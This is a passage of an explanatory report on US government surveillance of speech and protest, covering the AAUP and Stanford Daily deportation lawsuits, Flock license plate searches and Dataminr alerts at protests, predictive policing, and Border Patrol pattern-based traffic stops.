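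Amnesty objected that ICE makes the arrests that follow a State Department decision, whoever holds the contract. That is true, but if ICE used Palantir's software to locate a student, officials would already have chosen that student by other means. Babel X is the more plausible tool for finding posts, but the company that could say whether the government used it that way has not answered.

### The professors' lawsuit

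The two associations sued on March 25, 2025, the day agents arrested Öztürk. At the nine-day trial in July, the government's witnesses all denied that there was a policy of deporting people for their ideology. A government lawyer quoted the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, "anxiety is the dizziness of freedom", to suggest that the professors had caused their own fears.

The professors said they had limited their travel and speech. Nadje Al-Ali, a permanent resident who teaches at Brown University, canceled trips abroad and stopped work on an article about Hamas and Israel. Megan Hyska, a Canadian at Northwestern University, shelved an opinion article critical of the Trump administration. Bernhard Nickel, a German at Harvard, stopped protesting and signing public letters, and canceled a trip to see his terminally ill brother.

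On September 30, 2025, Young ruled for the associations. He agreed with the government that it had no plan to deport every pro-Palestinian noncitizen, but found that Rubio and Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had picked out a few people for public deportation to frighten the rest into silence. He wrote that the evidence met a stricter standard of proof than civil cases normally require. He also concluded that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same free speech rights as citizens.

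His finding about motive is an inference, because no document at trial stated such a plan. He praised the officials who denied having one as decent and credible, and concluded that their superiors had misused them. The inference is still well supported, since Armstrong had warned in his memos that courts might see the students' conduct as protected speech, and President Trump had publicly called Khalil's arrest the first of many.

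On January 22, 2026, the judge declared the government's practice unconstitutional and set it aside. He also gave extra protection to people who belonged to either association during the case. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the associations, if one of these members challenges a harmful change in immigration status, the court must presume that the government was punishing speech unless the government proves otherwise by clear and convincing evidence. *AAUP v. Rubio* (2026), an order issued the same day, unsealed exhibits that news organizations had requested.

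The appeals court in Boston has suspended the special protection for members while it considers the case. The government filed its latest brief on October 29, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's case page, *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, lists no date for argument. Appeals courts seldom reject a trial judge's findings of fact but decide legal questions afresh, so the government has a better chance of winning on the law than on the facts.

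### Is a visa a privilege?

Rubio's main defense was that nobody has a right to a visa. He argued that consular officers refuse visas every day, and that "if you have the power to deny, you have the power to revoke". He applied the same reasoning to green cards that people obtained after entering on a visa.

The statutes give the secretary of state some support. One lets the secretary or a consular officer revoke a visa "at any time, in his discretion", with no exception for speech. The foreign policy provision that the secretary used against permanent residents generally protects lawful speech, but he can override that protection by personally finding a compelling foreign policy interest. Older Supreme Court decisions also support him. In 1952 the Court let the government deport permanent residents over past membership of the Communist Party, and in 1972 it let the government refuse entry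 to a Marxist scholar.

Young concluded that the First Amendment protects lawfully present noncitizens to the same extent as citizens. On that view, the government may end a visa for many good reasons, but not to punish protected speech. Rubio's comparison with a visa refusal at an embassy is also weaker than he suggested, because a person already living in the country has constitutional rights that an applicant abroad generally lacks.

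A second judge reached a similar result in a suit by Stanford University's student newspaper. In *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026), decided on August 28, Judge Noël Wise ruled that the visa and deportation provisions the government relied on were unconstitutional. She found that the government's use of them discriminated based on viewpoint and was too vague, according to the Student Press Law Center's *Stanford Daily wins suit against targeting of international student speech* (2026).

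The Board of Immigration Appeals, a Justice Department body, disagreed on December 4, 2026. The ACLU's *Mohsen Mahdawi Appeals Deportation Order Based on Lawful Speech* (2026) reports that the board recognized Mahdawi's First Amendment rights as a permanent resident but held that deporting him for lawful speech does not violate them. To decide the question, the board overruled its long-standing position that it could not rule on most constitutional issues.

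### Public posts and the unions' lawsuit

Officials also defended the monitoring itself. One told Axios that it would be negligent to ignore publicly available information about visa applicants. This is a strong argument about privacy, since anyone can read a public post. But the challengers sued mainly under the First Amendment, which bars the government from punishing people for their viewpoints even when they speak publicly, as at a rally. Neither Young's ruling nor Wise's rested on a right to privacy.

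The United Automobile Workers, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers challenged the monitoring more directly when they sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security in New York on October 16, 2025. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that is helping to represent the unions, announced the suit (EFF, 2025). One of its lawyers said AI lets the government analyze viewpoints "on a scale that was never possible with human review alone", according to FedScoop's *State, DHS sued by union groups over AI-fueled surveillance programs*.

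The government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the unions lacked standing. A union can sue for its members if, among other conditions, at least one member could have sued alone. The unions therefore had to overcome *Laird v. Tatum*, which held that fear of surveillance is not enough to give someone standing.

Their brief, published by EFF (2026), claimed four injuries: the government discriminates against members' viewpoints, threatens them into silence, makes them open their social media accounts to the public, and deprives others of speech they have a right to hear. The third applies to people already in the country who must make their profiles public when they reapply for a visa. It most clearly distinguishes the case from *Laird*, in which the Army had demanded nothing from the activists. It also weakens the argument about public posts, since some posts would be public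 only because the government required it.

The unions supported these claims with reports from members. According to EFF, some had deleted posts or whole accounts, and others had avoided attending rallies or publicly identifying with their union. One member had declined to report a wage theft claim because they feared the monitoring.

According to EFF, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the suit on October 1, 2026, so the unions have met the standing requirement for now. The ruling does not establish that the program works as they describe, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. The unions can now seek documents and testimony, which could provide the first sworn evidence about any AI tools the agencies use.

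### Effects on citizens and permanent residents

Catch and Revoke began with student visas, but Khalil, Chung and Mahdawi are permanent residents, which makes them U.S. persons. Hatch's office was looking for noncitizens, but Canary Mission also profiles citizens, so analysts probably had to check citizens to rule them out. According to Amnesty International, Babel X can search for anyone, including citizens.

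Citizens also lose the chance to hear from noncitizen colleagues who stop speaking up. The AAUP's general counsel, Veena Dubal, testified that noncitizens who had been active in the association stopped attending its meetings or kept their cameras off. The Middle East Studies Association received noticeably fewer submissions for its annual meeting.

Citizens were also among the union members who told their unions that they had changed what they did online. According to EFF, members most often reported avoiding or changing criticism of the Trump administration, which suggests that the fear has spread well beyond speech about the war in Gaza.

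Wise warned that the next targets might include "anyone in the United States" who voices opinions the government dislikes, according to JNS's *Stanford student paper wins ruling against Trump administration’s speech-based deportation policy*. The immigration provisions in her case don't apply to citizens, so the government would have to use other powers to target them. Citizens have so far mostly reported self-censorship, which under *Laird* would give them little basis to sue on their own.

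## Police use of license plate readers and social media alerts at protests

The most detailed public evidence of police using commercial AI around protests comes from the search logs of Flock Safety, an Atlanta company whose roadside cameras read license plates. Between December 2024 and October 2025, more than 50 agencies searched its network in connection with protests, mostly without naming a crime. Some police departments have also used alert services, chiefly Dataminr, which scan social media and tell customers when and where people are gathering. Courts have mostly allowed the plate searches, and city councils have done more to limit them.

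### How Flock's network works

When a pickup truck with a union sticker on its bumper passes a Flock camera on the way to a rally, the camera photographs the back of the truck. Software reads the plate and identifies the color, make and model, along with details such as stickers and dents. It then sends this information, with the time and place, to a searchable database. Until August 2026, the standard setting deleted each record after 30 days unless police needed it as evidence.

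Flock operates more than 120,000 license plate cameras, according to the ACLU's *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*. More than 5,000 police departments in 49 states use them, according to a fact sheet from EFF (2026).

Each department owns the data from its cameras and can share it with others. An officer in another state can therefore search thousands of departments' cameras at once by entering the truck's plate, or just "red pickup" and a time window. The search returns a list of sightings but doesn't identify the driver, so the officer has to look up the registered owner separately. A sighting near a rally also doesn't show that the driver attended, since the truck may only have been passing through.

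Officers must enter a reason before searching Flock's system, which logs that reason along with the agency, the date and the number of camera networks searched. The system keeps these logs longer than the pictures, so outsiders could later study ten months of searches.

Flock's AI features can also watch for vehicles that match a plain-language description. 404 Media's *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters* describes a 2025 training webinar in which a Flock employee, Caity Peak, prepared for an illegal car show by asking the software for an alert whenever a car with multicolored wheels passed any of five cameras. Peak's presentation, not the software, determined what was suspicious, and its list included mismatched wheels, car-club stickers and covered plates. Police could search for a political sticker in the same way, though the protest searches made public so far include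 no example.

Another product, Flock Nova, combines plate sightings with police files, jail records and material from the internet. In Peak's demonstration, it linked a driver to a car club and to earlier police stops, and Peak said these links would justify towing the car for 90 days instead of only issuing a citation. If police treated a protest group the same way, lawful membership in it could count against a driver at a traffic stop.

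The webinar also used one of the 2025 "No Kings" protests against President Trump as an example. Peak showed a commander's screen with live video of the march, traffic conditions and floor plans of nearby buildings. She argued that police could monitor a protest this way without officers on the ground "making it worse, getting attention". Her argument is reasonable, since a heavy police presence can raise tension. But this kind of monitoring is continuous observation of a crowd, which is hard to reconcile with Flock's public description of its plate readers as devices that take isolated pictures of passing cars.

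### What the logs show

In November 2025 EFF published an analysis of more than 12 million license plate searches by more than 3,900 agencies, using data it obtained through public records requests. Agencies logged hundreds of searches related to protests, and nineteen agencies ran searches that appeared to correspond to the No Kings rallies of June and October 2025. In many cases the only reason given was the word "protest".

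The searches varied in breadth. Police in Beaumont, Texas, looked for two vehicles across 1,774 camera networks and listed the reason as "KINGS DAY PROTEST". Police in Tempe, Arizona, searched 425 networks for any red vehicle in a certain time window, apparently without a particular plate in mind. Three agencies searched for members of Direct Action Everywhere, an animal rights group that uses civil disobedience. One of them, the California Highway Patrol, logged dozens of searches in a single day for a "DXE Operation".

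Some searches protected protesters. An officer in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 searches after a tip that someone planned to cause harm during protests, and an Arizona officer looked into a "rock threat" linked to No Kings. Members of Direct Action Everywhere have faced criminal prosecution, so officers may have been investigating a specific offense.

EFF's count almost certainly misses some protest searches, because it includes only those in which the officer mentioned a protest or something similar, and about 20 percent of all the searches gave vague reasons such as "investigation". It almost certainly overstates others, since a search labeled "protest" may have followed a real assault or act of vandalism. The logs also don't show what the officers did with the results.

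Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, logged at least 38 protest searches, more than most agencies. Captain Shane Tuell told the Tulsa Flyer (2026) that the department uses the cameras only after someone has done something bad, such as assaulting a person in the crowd. He was not aware of any arrests at protests in 2025. But the city's public safety commissioner, Laurel Roberts, told a council member that it "would not be unusual to monitor vehicles coming and going from protests" even when no crime had been committed. Another council member, Karen Gilbert, who supports the cameras, said police might record the plate of a car that had circled a protest several times, in case it appeared at another one, and treat that as "probable cause to have a conversation" with the owner. Driving to two protests is not evidence of a crime, and the practice Gilbert describes would identify repeat protesters. Tuell's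 account may be right for all 38 searches, but these comments suggest that city officials disagree about the limits.

Flock's main reply is that such searches are rare. Flock Safety's *Is Flock Mass Surveillance?* (2026) puts the share of agencies that searched for protest activity at 0.48 percent. That figure counts only the 19 agencies linked to No Kings, and including all of the more than 50 agencies that EFF identified raises it to about 1.3 percent. Either way, protest searches made up fewer than one in 10,000 searches, and the logs do not support a claim that police routinely use Flock against protesters.

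EFF also objects that the cameras record everyone who drives to a march before any officer has a reason to search. Flock cannot rebut this objection with its percentages. Whether such recording amounts to mass surveillance depends on whether collecting the data is enough or someone also has to look at it. Flock stresses that most of its images are deleted without anyone seeing them.

### Federal agents and local cameras

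Federal agents have searched Flock's network directly and through local police. In *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025), Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, acknowledged that the company had run "limited pilots" with CBP and with ICE's criminal investigations branch. He also admitted that some of the company's earlier public statements had been inaccurate.

During the trial period, a few days after the June No Kings protest, the Border Patrol, part of CBP, ran three searches for a vehicle under the label "Portland Riots". It also ran seven searches on a motorist who had raised a middle finger at vehicles carrying detainees. Agents alleged that he then pulled in front of one of the vehicles and slowed down, forcing it to brake hard. Prosecutors charged him in federal court, and the search log listed the same law on impeding officers that the government has used against people who follow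 ICE agents. The alleged braking, unlike the gesture, would be a legitimate reason to search.

Flock has since paused the Border Patrol's access, according to EFF. Immigration agents could still get data through local police, some of whom ran searches for them or lent them logins. 404 Media's *California Cops Investigate ‘Immigration Protest’ With AI-Camera System* found that departments in California were illegally sharing plate data with agencies in other states, which ran searches for ICE. ICE could therefore get a city's data through another department even if the city had never agreed to help.

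### The police case for the cameras

Police describe license plate readers as one of their most useful tools. In Tulsa, Tuell called them "invaluable" in solving homicides, including a shooting at a 2025 Juneteenth event, and credited them with helping to recover nearly $4 million in property since 2022. After a man killed 14 people on Bourbon Street in New Orleans on January 1, 2025, officers used cameras and plate readers to map his movements from the time he arrived in the city. *Flock lays off over quarter of staff after nationwide backlash* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Flock's founders say they hear thanks from crime victims every day.

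These examples show that the cameras can help with serious crimes, but the examples come from the police and the company and don't show how many of the cases officers would have solved anyway. In New Orleans, the readers helped reconstruct an attack that had already happened. There is even less evidence that the cameras help at protests. If Tulsa's police made no arrests at protests in 2025, their 38 searches raised concerns but produced no known results.

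### Flock's new safeguards

In June 2025, Flock introduced a filter to block searches that state law forbids, such as abortion-related searches in Illinois. According to the ACLU, officers soon found that the system would accept "investigation" or "hehehe" as a reason for a search. Flock then replaced the open text box with a menu of approved reasons, but an officer can still pick a false one. In April 2026, it launched a tool that flags unusual search behavior for a supervisor.

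The largest changes came on August 13, 2026, after dozens of cases in which officers had abused the system, some of them to stalk people. Langley (2026) announced in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that the recommended retention period would drop from 30 days to seven. Officers would have to enter a case code for each search, and the flagging tool would become mandatory and would lock out users who behaved abnormally. Cities could also choose which offenses other departments may search their cameras for, allowing searches for stolen cars, for example, but not for immigration enforcement. Langley told Fortune (2026) that customers would have to adopt many of these safeguards by January 1.

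Flock describes the new retention period as the default for new police customers, but agencies can keep data for up to a year if an elected official or governing body approves, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Officers can also keep records tied to a case for longer. The ACLU called the shorter period a possible "step in the right direction" but warned that this exception could preserve large amounts of data on innocent drivers if it saves everything an officer searches, not only the matching records.

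A seven-day limit would prevent police from looking back over a month of someone's travel. It would do little about searches like those in Beaumont, Tempe and Spokane County, Washington, because officers there searched on the day of the June protest or the day after. The offense filter would help more if a city used it to refuse protest searches, but it relies on officers giving an honest reason. The ACLU notes that no independent evaluator has tested the flagging tool, so nobody knows what share of misuse it catches. In December 2026 Flock promised another product against misuse without explaining how it would work, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026).

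### Do police need a warrant?

Most courts have held that police use of license plate readers does not violate the Fourth Amendment. Judges reason that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public roads, and that scattered cameras capture too little to reveal all of a person's movements. A federal judge in Virginia used that reasoning to reject a lawsuit against the city of Norfolk, and the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, has appealed the ruling.

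On October 1, 2026, Judge Sara Hill of the federal court in Tulsa ruled the other way, holding that a county deputy had needed a warrant to search Flock for Melisa Kyle's car. The deputy had noticed her California plate and run the search before stopping her. It returned more than 50 sightings of the car in several states over a month. He questioned her about her travels and found methamphetamine, which Hill excluded from evidence. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) reports that he had typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons for the search without having seen a violation or gathered evidence of a crime.

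Hill relied heavily on *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court's June ruling on phone locations. The government usually argues that anyone can see a car on the road, and she answered that phones also move through public places. In her view, plate searches become a constitutional problem when police can "indiscriminately and passively catalog your whereabouts over an extended period of time". According to a law professor cited in *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026), no court had previously required a warrant for any plate search.

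Other judges have not followed Hill. The next day a California judge dismissed a lawsuit that challenged San Jose's cameras under the state constitution. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in November Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, refused to exclude plate evidence in a child sex trafficking case. Lewis found that Flock provides only "a snapshot of the suspect's location", because a car has to pass a camera before the system records anything. He would not rule on what the network might become. Flock expects a higher court to overturn Hill's decision.

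Both judges describe the technology accurately, but they disagree partly about how many snapshots add up to a record of someone's life. Fifty sightings in a month reveal much more than one. Lewis's approach leaves the question open until the network is so dense that courts must answer it, and by then police will depend on the network.

Even Hill's ruling might not protect people who drive to a rally, because she objected to a month of tracking and a search for cars near a march might cover one afternoon. *Chatrie*, which protected just two hours of phone data, gives protesters a better argument. Lawyers could also argue that searching for protesters violates the First Amendment, but neither Kyle's case nor the one in Alabama involved a protest.

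### Cities and states

Opponents have had more success with city councils. Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). San Diego's council later voted unanimously to shut off the city's Flock cameras, as DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026) reported. Lincoln Park, Michigan, covered its cameras with black plastic bags while its council considered what to do.

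Besides protest searches, opponents of license plate readers cited help to immigration agents, officers who stalked people, and a Texas search of 83,000 cameras for a woman who had reportedly had an abortion. The sheriff there said that her family feared for her life and that he was not trying to stop her from leaving the state.

Opposition to license plate readers crosses party lines. The libertarian Cato Institute has published criticism of Flock as a tool that can track dissenters. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), reporter Sam Biddle said "the entire political spectrum hates these", an exaggeration, since thousands of departments still use them. Langley told officers at a private police conference that the backlash was not real, according to leaked audio reported by 404 Media. In December 2026 Flock cut 391 jobs, about 28 percent of its staff, after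 growing more slowly than it expected.

A city can end its contract but not its neighbors', so cameras in nearby towns can still record its residents' cars. State law could solve this. Flock said in April 2026 that five states had passed laws on plate readers, according to Georgia CEO's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance* (2026). More than a dozen states regulate some kind of police technology, but there is no consistent national framework. Passing a law is not enough, since California police shared data out of state despite a ban. Some departments have their own rules against monitoring protected speech with plate readers, but an officer who types only "protest" when running a search may be breaking such a rule without anyone noticing.

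### Dataminr's alerts

License plate searches generally start from a vehicle, while Dataminr alerts its customers to events, often before they happen. The company buys access to X's entire stream of public posts and also scans services such as Telegram. Its software looks for signs of breaking news, from fires to demonstrations, and within minutes sends customers a short summary on the subjects they have chosen. Its customers include newsrooms, companies, the police and the Defense Department.

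Dataminr relies partly on human analysts to find material for police. Company insiders told The Intercept (2020) that these analysts ran constant keyword searches, and that the results often amounted to racial profiling. Dataminr denied that its analysts were biased.

The documented protest alerts go back to 2020, when The Intercept reported that Dataminr had tracked the demonstrations over George Floyd's killing and passed information to government customers. Emails later showed that the Minneapolis police had received alerts. The Los Angeles police said they had only tried the product and had not used it for those protests, but emails that L.A. TACO obtained showed that the department had received dozens of posts about the protests. One was about gunfire downtown, which any police department would want to know about.

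After the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, the U.S. Marshals Service received regular alerts with the times and places of abortion rights rallies, including planned ones, according to The Intercept (2023).

The fullest record concerns protests over the war in Gaza. Emails obtained by The Intercept (2025) show that Dataminr alerted the Los Angeles police to more than 50 protests between October 2023 and April 2024, at least a dozen of them in advance. The department's feeds had titles such as "LA unrest" and "Domestic Demonstrations Awareness". Some alerts concerned rallies in Chicago, Philadelphia and Boston, where Los Angeles officers have no role. In one case, a Dataminr account manager emailed three officers about a planned protest and linked to a professor's post.

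The alerts also contained mistakes. Talia Jane, a journalist whose posts Dataminr had summarized, said the company had blamed protesters for closing a road that the New York police had closed. Angry posts by Taylor Swift fans about Ticketmaster reached officers as "L.A. Threats and Disruptions". The emails do not show whether the police acted on any of the protest alerts, and neither the department nor Dataminr answered The Intercept's questions.

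None of these emails shows an alert going to a military unit. But a Dataminr spokesperson had said that every user of its First Alert service has access to the same alerts, so a military customer could have chosen to receive alerts about the same protests.

### News service or surveillance?

Dataminr maintains that it reports news. Any user of X could read the posts. Police also have good reasons to know that thousands of people will be in the street, since they have to redirect traffic and may have to keep rival groups apart. They get the same information when a newspaper announces a march.

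The comparison works for a single large rally but less well for the whole service. Dataminr has claimed in marketing to police that 30,000 people working around the clock could process only 1 percent of the data it takes in each day, so no ordinary user could find what it finds. A customer that asks for a standing feed of demonstrations has also chosen to monitor protest. The Army's agents in the 1960s also used public sources, and the Senate still objected to their files. However, the published alerts describe events more than people, and a list of upcoming marches is much less intrusive than a file on each marcher.

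For years, X's terms have barred outside companies from using its data to monitor "sensitive events", including protests, rallies and community organizing meetings. Twitter, and later X, nevertheless kept Dataminr as an official partner, arguing that its service cannot be surveillance because the posts are public. Neither has explained how that argument fits with the ban on monitoring protests. The rule gives protesters little protection because only X can enforce it, and Dataminr pays X for the data.

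The Los Angeles emails end in April 2024, and no comparable set of Dataminr alerts covers the protests of 2025 and 2026, though police intelligence offices did follow those protests. Before the October 2025 No Kings rallies, an intelligence center in central California listed Sacramento, Fresno and Stockton among the protest sites. The center is one of 79 federally supported "fusion centers" where agencies share information. Biometric Update's *Surveillance shadows No Kings protests* reports that the center acknowledged in its bulletin that organizers had billed the events as "non-violent", but promised "additional intelligence products". The bulletin is evidence that police were gathering intelligence on peaceful rallies, but not that they used Dataminr or any other AI product to do it.

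## Predicting crime and political violence before it happens

Critics use "pre-crime", a word from a 1956 story by Philip K. Dick, for three practices. Police forecast where crime is likely to happen. Police and federal agents also use arrest, travel or financial records to score how likely individuals are to break the law. And investigators sometimes look into people partly because of their political beliefs, hoping to stop violence before anyone plans it.

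Predictive policing includes forecasting where crime will happen and scoring people for risk, and both usually depend on software. Investigating people's beliefs doesn't require software, although AI can make it much easier to find people who hold particular beliefs. Local police tried both forms of predictive policing for years, with poor results, and the Border Patrol now uses a similar method to pick out drivers. The main recent order on political violence, NSPM-7, covers beliefs as well as crimes and does not mention AI.

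### Forecasts of places

Place forecasting grew out of the old police practice of marking crimes on a map. The best-known commercial product, PredPol (later renamed Geolitica), used the type, place and time of past crimes to predict where more would occur, and marked those areas with boxes about 500 feet on a side. Officers were supposed to patrol the boxes when they had time. The software used no information about individuals.

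In 2023 the news sites The Markup and Wired compared 23,631 of the company's 2018 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes later reported there. Fewer than 100 predictions matched a reported crime, a success rate of under half a percent. A police captain said officers had seldom, if ever, used the software.

That rate may make the product look somewhat worse than it was. Crime on any one block during any one shift is rare, so a forecast can do better than chance and still nearly always be wrong. In 2015 the company's founders and academic colleagues published field trials from Los Angeles and Kent, England, in which the software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as a human analyst did. They also found that patrols in Los Angeles that followed the forecasts reduced crime by about 7 percent. The founders had a financial interest in the result, but the Plainfield figures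 are consistent with a modest improvement on a very low rate.

Another objection is that police records show where officers have looked for crime as well as where it happened. In 2016 the researchers Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published method on drug arrests in Oakland, California. It would have sent officers mostly back to Black neighborhoods where they had already made many arrests, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. PredPol said it did not forecast drug crimes, partly for this reason. A forecast of disorder based on past protest arrests would have the same weakness, because the number of arrests at a march depends heavily on how police handle it.

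Los Angeles stopped using the software in 2020. Santa Cruz, California, one of the first cities to try it, banned predictive policing the same year. The company that made the software closed at the end of 2023.

### Forecasts of protests

Predicting where and when people will protest is a form of place forecasting, and the national security agencies have paid for research on it since the 2000s, mostly about other countries. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a system for forecasting rebellions and crises abroad. The intelligence agencies' research arm funded the best-documented project, EMBERS, which was developed by a team led by Virginia Tech. From 2012 it used tweets, news and other public data to forecast protests in ten Latin American countries. One simple method was to search for posts and articles that mentioned a future date for a march.

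On January 29, 2026, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed reported in Byline Times, a British news outlet, that Palantir had researched protest prediction for the U.S. Army. The report is plausible because Palantir is a major Army contractor, but the research would be Palantir's own only if the company ran the study. A company's name can also appear on a research paper because its software handled the data or because it employs one of the writers.

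Studies in this field usually test whether a model would have anticipated protests that have already happened, and a good score on old data does not mean a commander has a working forecast. Ahmed's report is therefore evidence that the Army is interested in the subject, but not that it has forecast, or acted against, an American protest.

If the Army did use such a tool in the United States, the legal position would depend on what data the Army kept. A forecast of the number of marches in each city contains no names, much like the lists of coming protests that the Army's computer printed in 1969. But the models are trained on posts by identifiable people, and a unit that kept those posts would be collecting information on civilians, which Directive 5200.27 restricts.

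### Scores for people

Chicago's police ran the best-known scoring program. Starting in 2013, they listed people whom an algorithm rated most likely to be involved in a shooting, as shooter or victim. The first version named 426 people, and a later one scored about 400,000. Officers visited some people with high scores to warn them and offer social services.

In 2016 the research organization RAND compared the first 426 people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. RAND suggested this might be because officers had used the list to look for suspects. The police replied that RAND had studied an early version of the model, which they had since improved. They dropped the scores in November 2019, and the city's inspector general criticized the program two months later.

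The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, also scored residents, including teenagers, and repeatedly sent deputies to some of their homes. The Institute for Justice sued on behalf of several families. In a 2024 settlement, the office admitted violating their constitutional rights. The families had a much easier time in court than people who suspect secret monitoring, because deputies had come to their doors.

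### Why rare violence is hard to predict

Analysts who screen a large population for something rare mostly flag the wrong people, as in the road-blockade example, and political violence is much rarer than blocking a road. Suppose 100 of a city's 1,000,000 people will commit political violence in the next year, and the police have a test that is right 99 percent of the time, both for people who will be violent and for people who won't. The test would flag 99 of the people who will be violent and 9,999 others, so only about 1 percent of the people flagged would go on to commit violence.

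The police could not follow up on everyone who was flagged. The FBI (2026) asked Congress to fund 14,190 special agents for 2027, and assigning one to each person flagged in a single city would take about seven in ten of those agents.

A more accurate test would wrongly flag fewer people, but most of its flags could still be wrong. If a test that was right 99.9 percent of the time screened a million people, 100 of them dangerous, it would flag about 100 dangerous people and 1,000 others, so about ten of every eleven flags would be wrong. No known test of future political violence is nearly that accurate.

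Checking the flagged people with a second test would help more. If the second test were also right 99 percent of the time and made its mistakes independently, about 98 dangerous people and 100 others would still be flagged. Independence is hard to achieve, though. An analyst who checks a language model's conclusion by reading the model's summary of the same posts will probably repeat many of its mistakes.

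Defenders of threat investigation can fairly reply that police rarely start with a whole city and instead start with a tip, such as a report that someone has bought a rifle and named a target. The FBI received more than two million calls and electronic tips in the 2025 fiscal year, and more than 6,800 of them concerned threats to life. That is about one in 300, a much higher rate than the one in 10,000 in the example, and the people who sent in the tips had some specific reason for concern. The low rate in the example is therefore a reason not to scan everyone's posts or travel, but police can still have good reason to follow up a threat.

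The harm from false alarms also depends on how the government responds. An unneeded offer of job training does little harm, but a roadside search, a place on a watchlist, or an investigation that reaches someone's employer or bank does much more.

### How the Border Patrol picks out drivers

The Border Patrol runs the largest known American program that uses people's ordinary behavior to predict who is breaking the law. Tau and Burke (2025) described it for the Associated Press in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, after interviewing eight former officials and reviewing thousands of pages of records.

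The Border Patrol hides many of the program's license plate readers in roadside equipment such as orange traffic barrels. It also gets data from readers run by the Drug Enforcement Administration, local police and private companies. Software uses the sightings to build a pattern of life for each vehicle, and an algorithm flags unusual patterns for a person to review. The agency sets its own criteria, and people have come under suspicion for driving on back roads, renting a car or making a short trip to the border region. Tau and Burke could not determine exactly how the algorithm defines an odd route.

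Agents who find a flagged vehicle suspicious may ask local police to stop it. Officers call these "whisper" or "wall" stops, because the traffic violation they cite conceals the tip. One deputy testified that he wrote "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his reports to acknowledge a tip without saying where it came from. Former officials said the Border Patrol had proposed dropping criminal charges rather than reveal where its hidden cameras were.

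CBP, the Border Patrol's parent agency, said it uses license plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that strict policies and the Constitution govern their use. It would not give details, citing national security.

The agency has published no success rate. A former agent in California said 85 percent of searches found contraband once he learned which patterns to look for, while a former official in another sector knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. Both spoke anonymously and from memory. An agent who chose the best leads could also have done far better than the program as a whole.

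### From plate data to a roadside search

In March 2022, Alek Schott drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, for work and stayed the night at a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border. In the morning he met a female colleague there, and they drove to a business meeting. Court records show that federal agents knew all of this. The Border Patrol looks for quick trips toward the border and back, but the published account does not make clear whether software or an agent flagged him first.

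The Border Patrol asked the sheriff's office in Bexar County, which includes San Antonio, to stop Schott on his way home. Deputy Joel Babb, who belonged to a WhatsApp group in which federal agents and Texas officers traded tips, pulled him over. Babb said that Schott's truck had drifted over the line at the edge of the highway. Schott's lawyers wrote in the Institute for Justice's *Original Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Retrospective Relief* (2023) that video showed the truck staying in its lane.

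Babb questioned Schott about his work, family and travel and put him in the back of a patrol car. A drug dog sniffed the truck, and deputies emptied every bag and compartment onto its floor. They found nothing and let him go after more than an hour. "Nine times out of 10, this is what happens," Babb said. If that is a fair estimate, the searches turned up nothing far more often than the former agent in California claimed.

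Babb later testified about traffic law that "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for". These stops are hard to challenge because nearly everyone breaks some traffic rule on a long drive, and the Supreme Court held in *Whren v. United States* (1996) that a stop is lawful if the driver broke one, whatever the officer's actual reason. However, the Court ruled in 2015 that police may not prolong a stop for a dog sniff without reasonable suspicion beyond the traffic violation.

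On September 28, 2026, a federal jury found Bexar County liable. The Institute for Justice's headline, *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026), goes further than the verdict. *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026) reports that the decision centered on evidence that the traffic violation had not happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. The defendants were the county and its officers, and the jury did not decide whether the Border Patrol may track drivers and predict who is smuggling. The verdict gives other sheriffs a good reason to hesitate before acting on a tip, because a county may have to pay if its deputy invents a violation, but it does little for a driver who was actually speeding.

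In February 2025 a police officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo at the Border Patrol's request, citing a speed of 50 miles per hour in a 45 zone. Gutierrez Lugo was driving for a company that carries packages from immigrant families to Mexico. A search found no contraband, but the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he had thousands of dollars in cash, which his employer said came from customers. Prosecutors brought no charges and dropped their effort to keep the money and the truck. The employer estimated his legal costs at $20,000.

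### Financial records

In September 2026, Cox (2026) reported for 404 Media in *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* that the program used financial data as well as travel data. He described Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams and identified one in Spokane, Washington, and another in Laredo, Texas. The Border Patrol has 20 sectors and would not say whether others have such teams.

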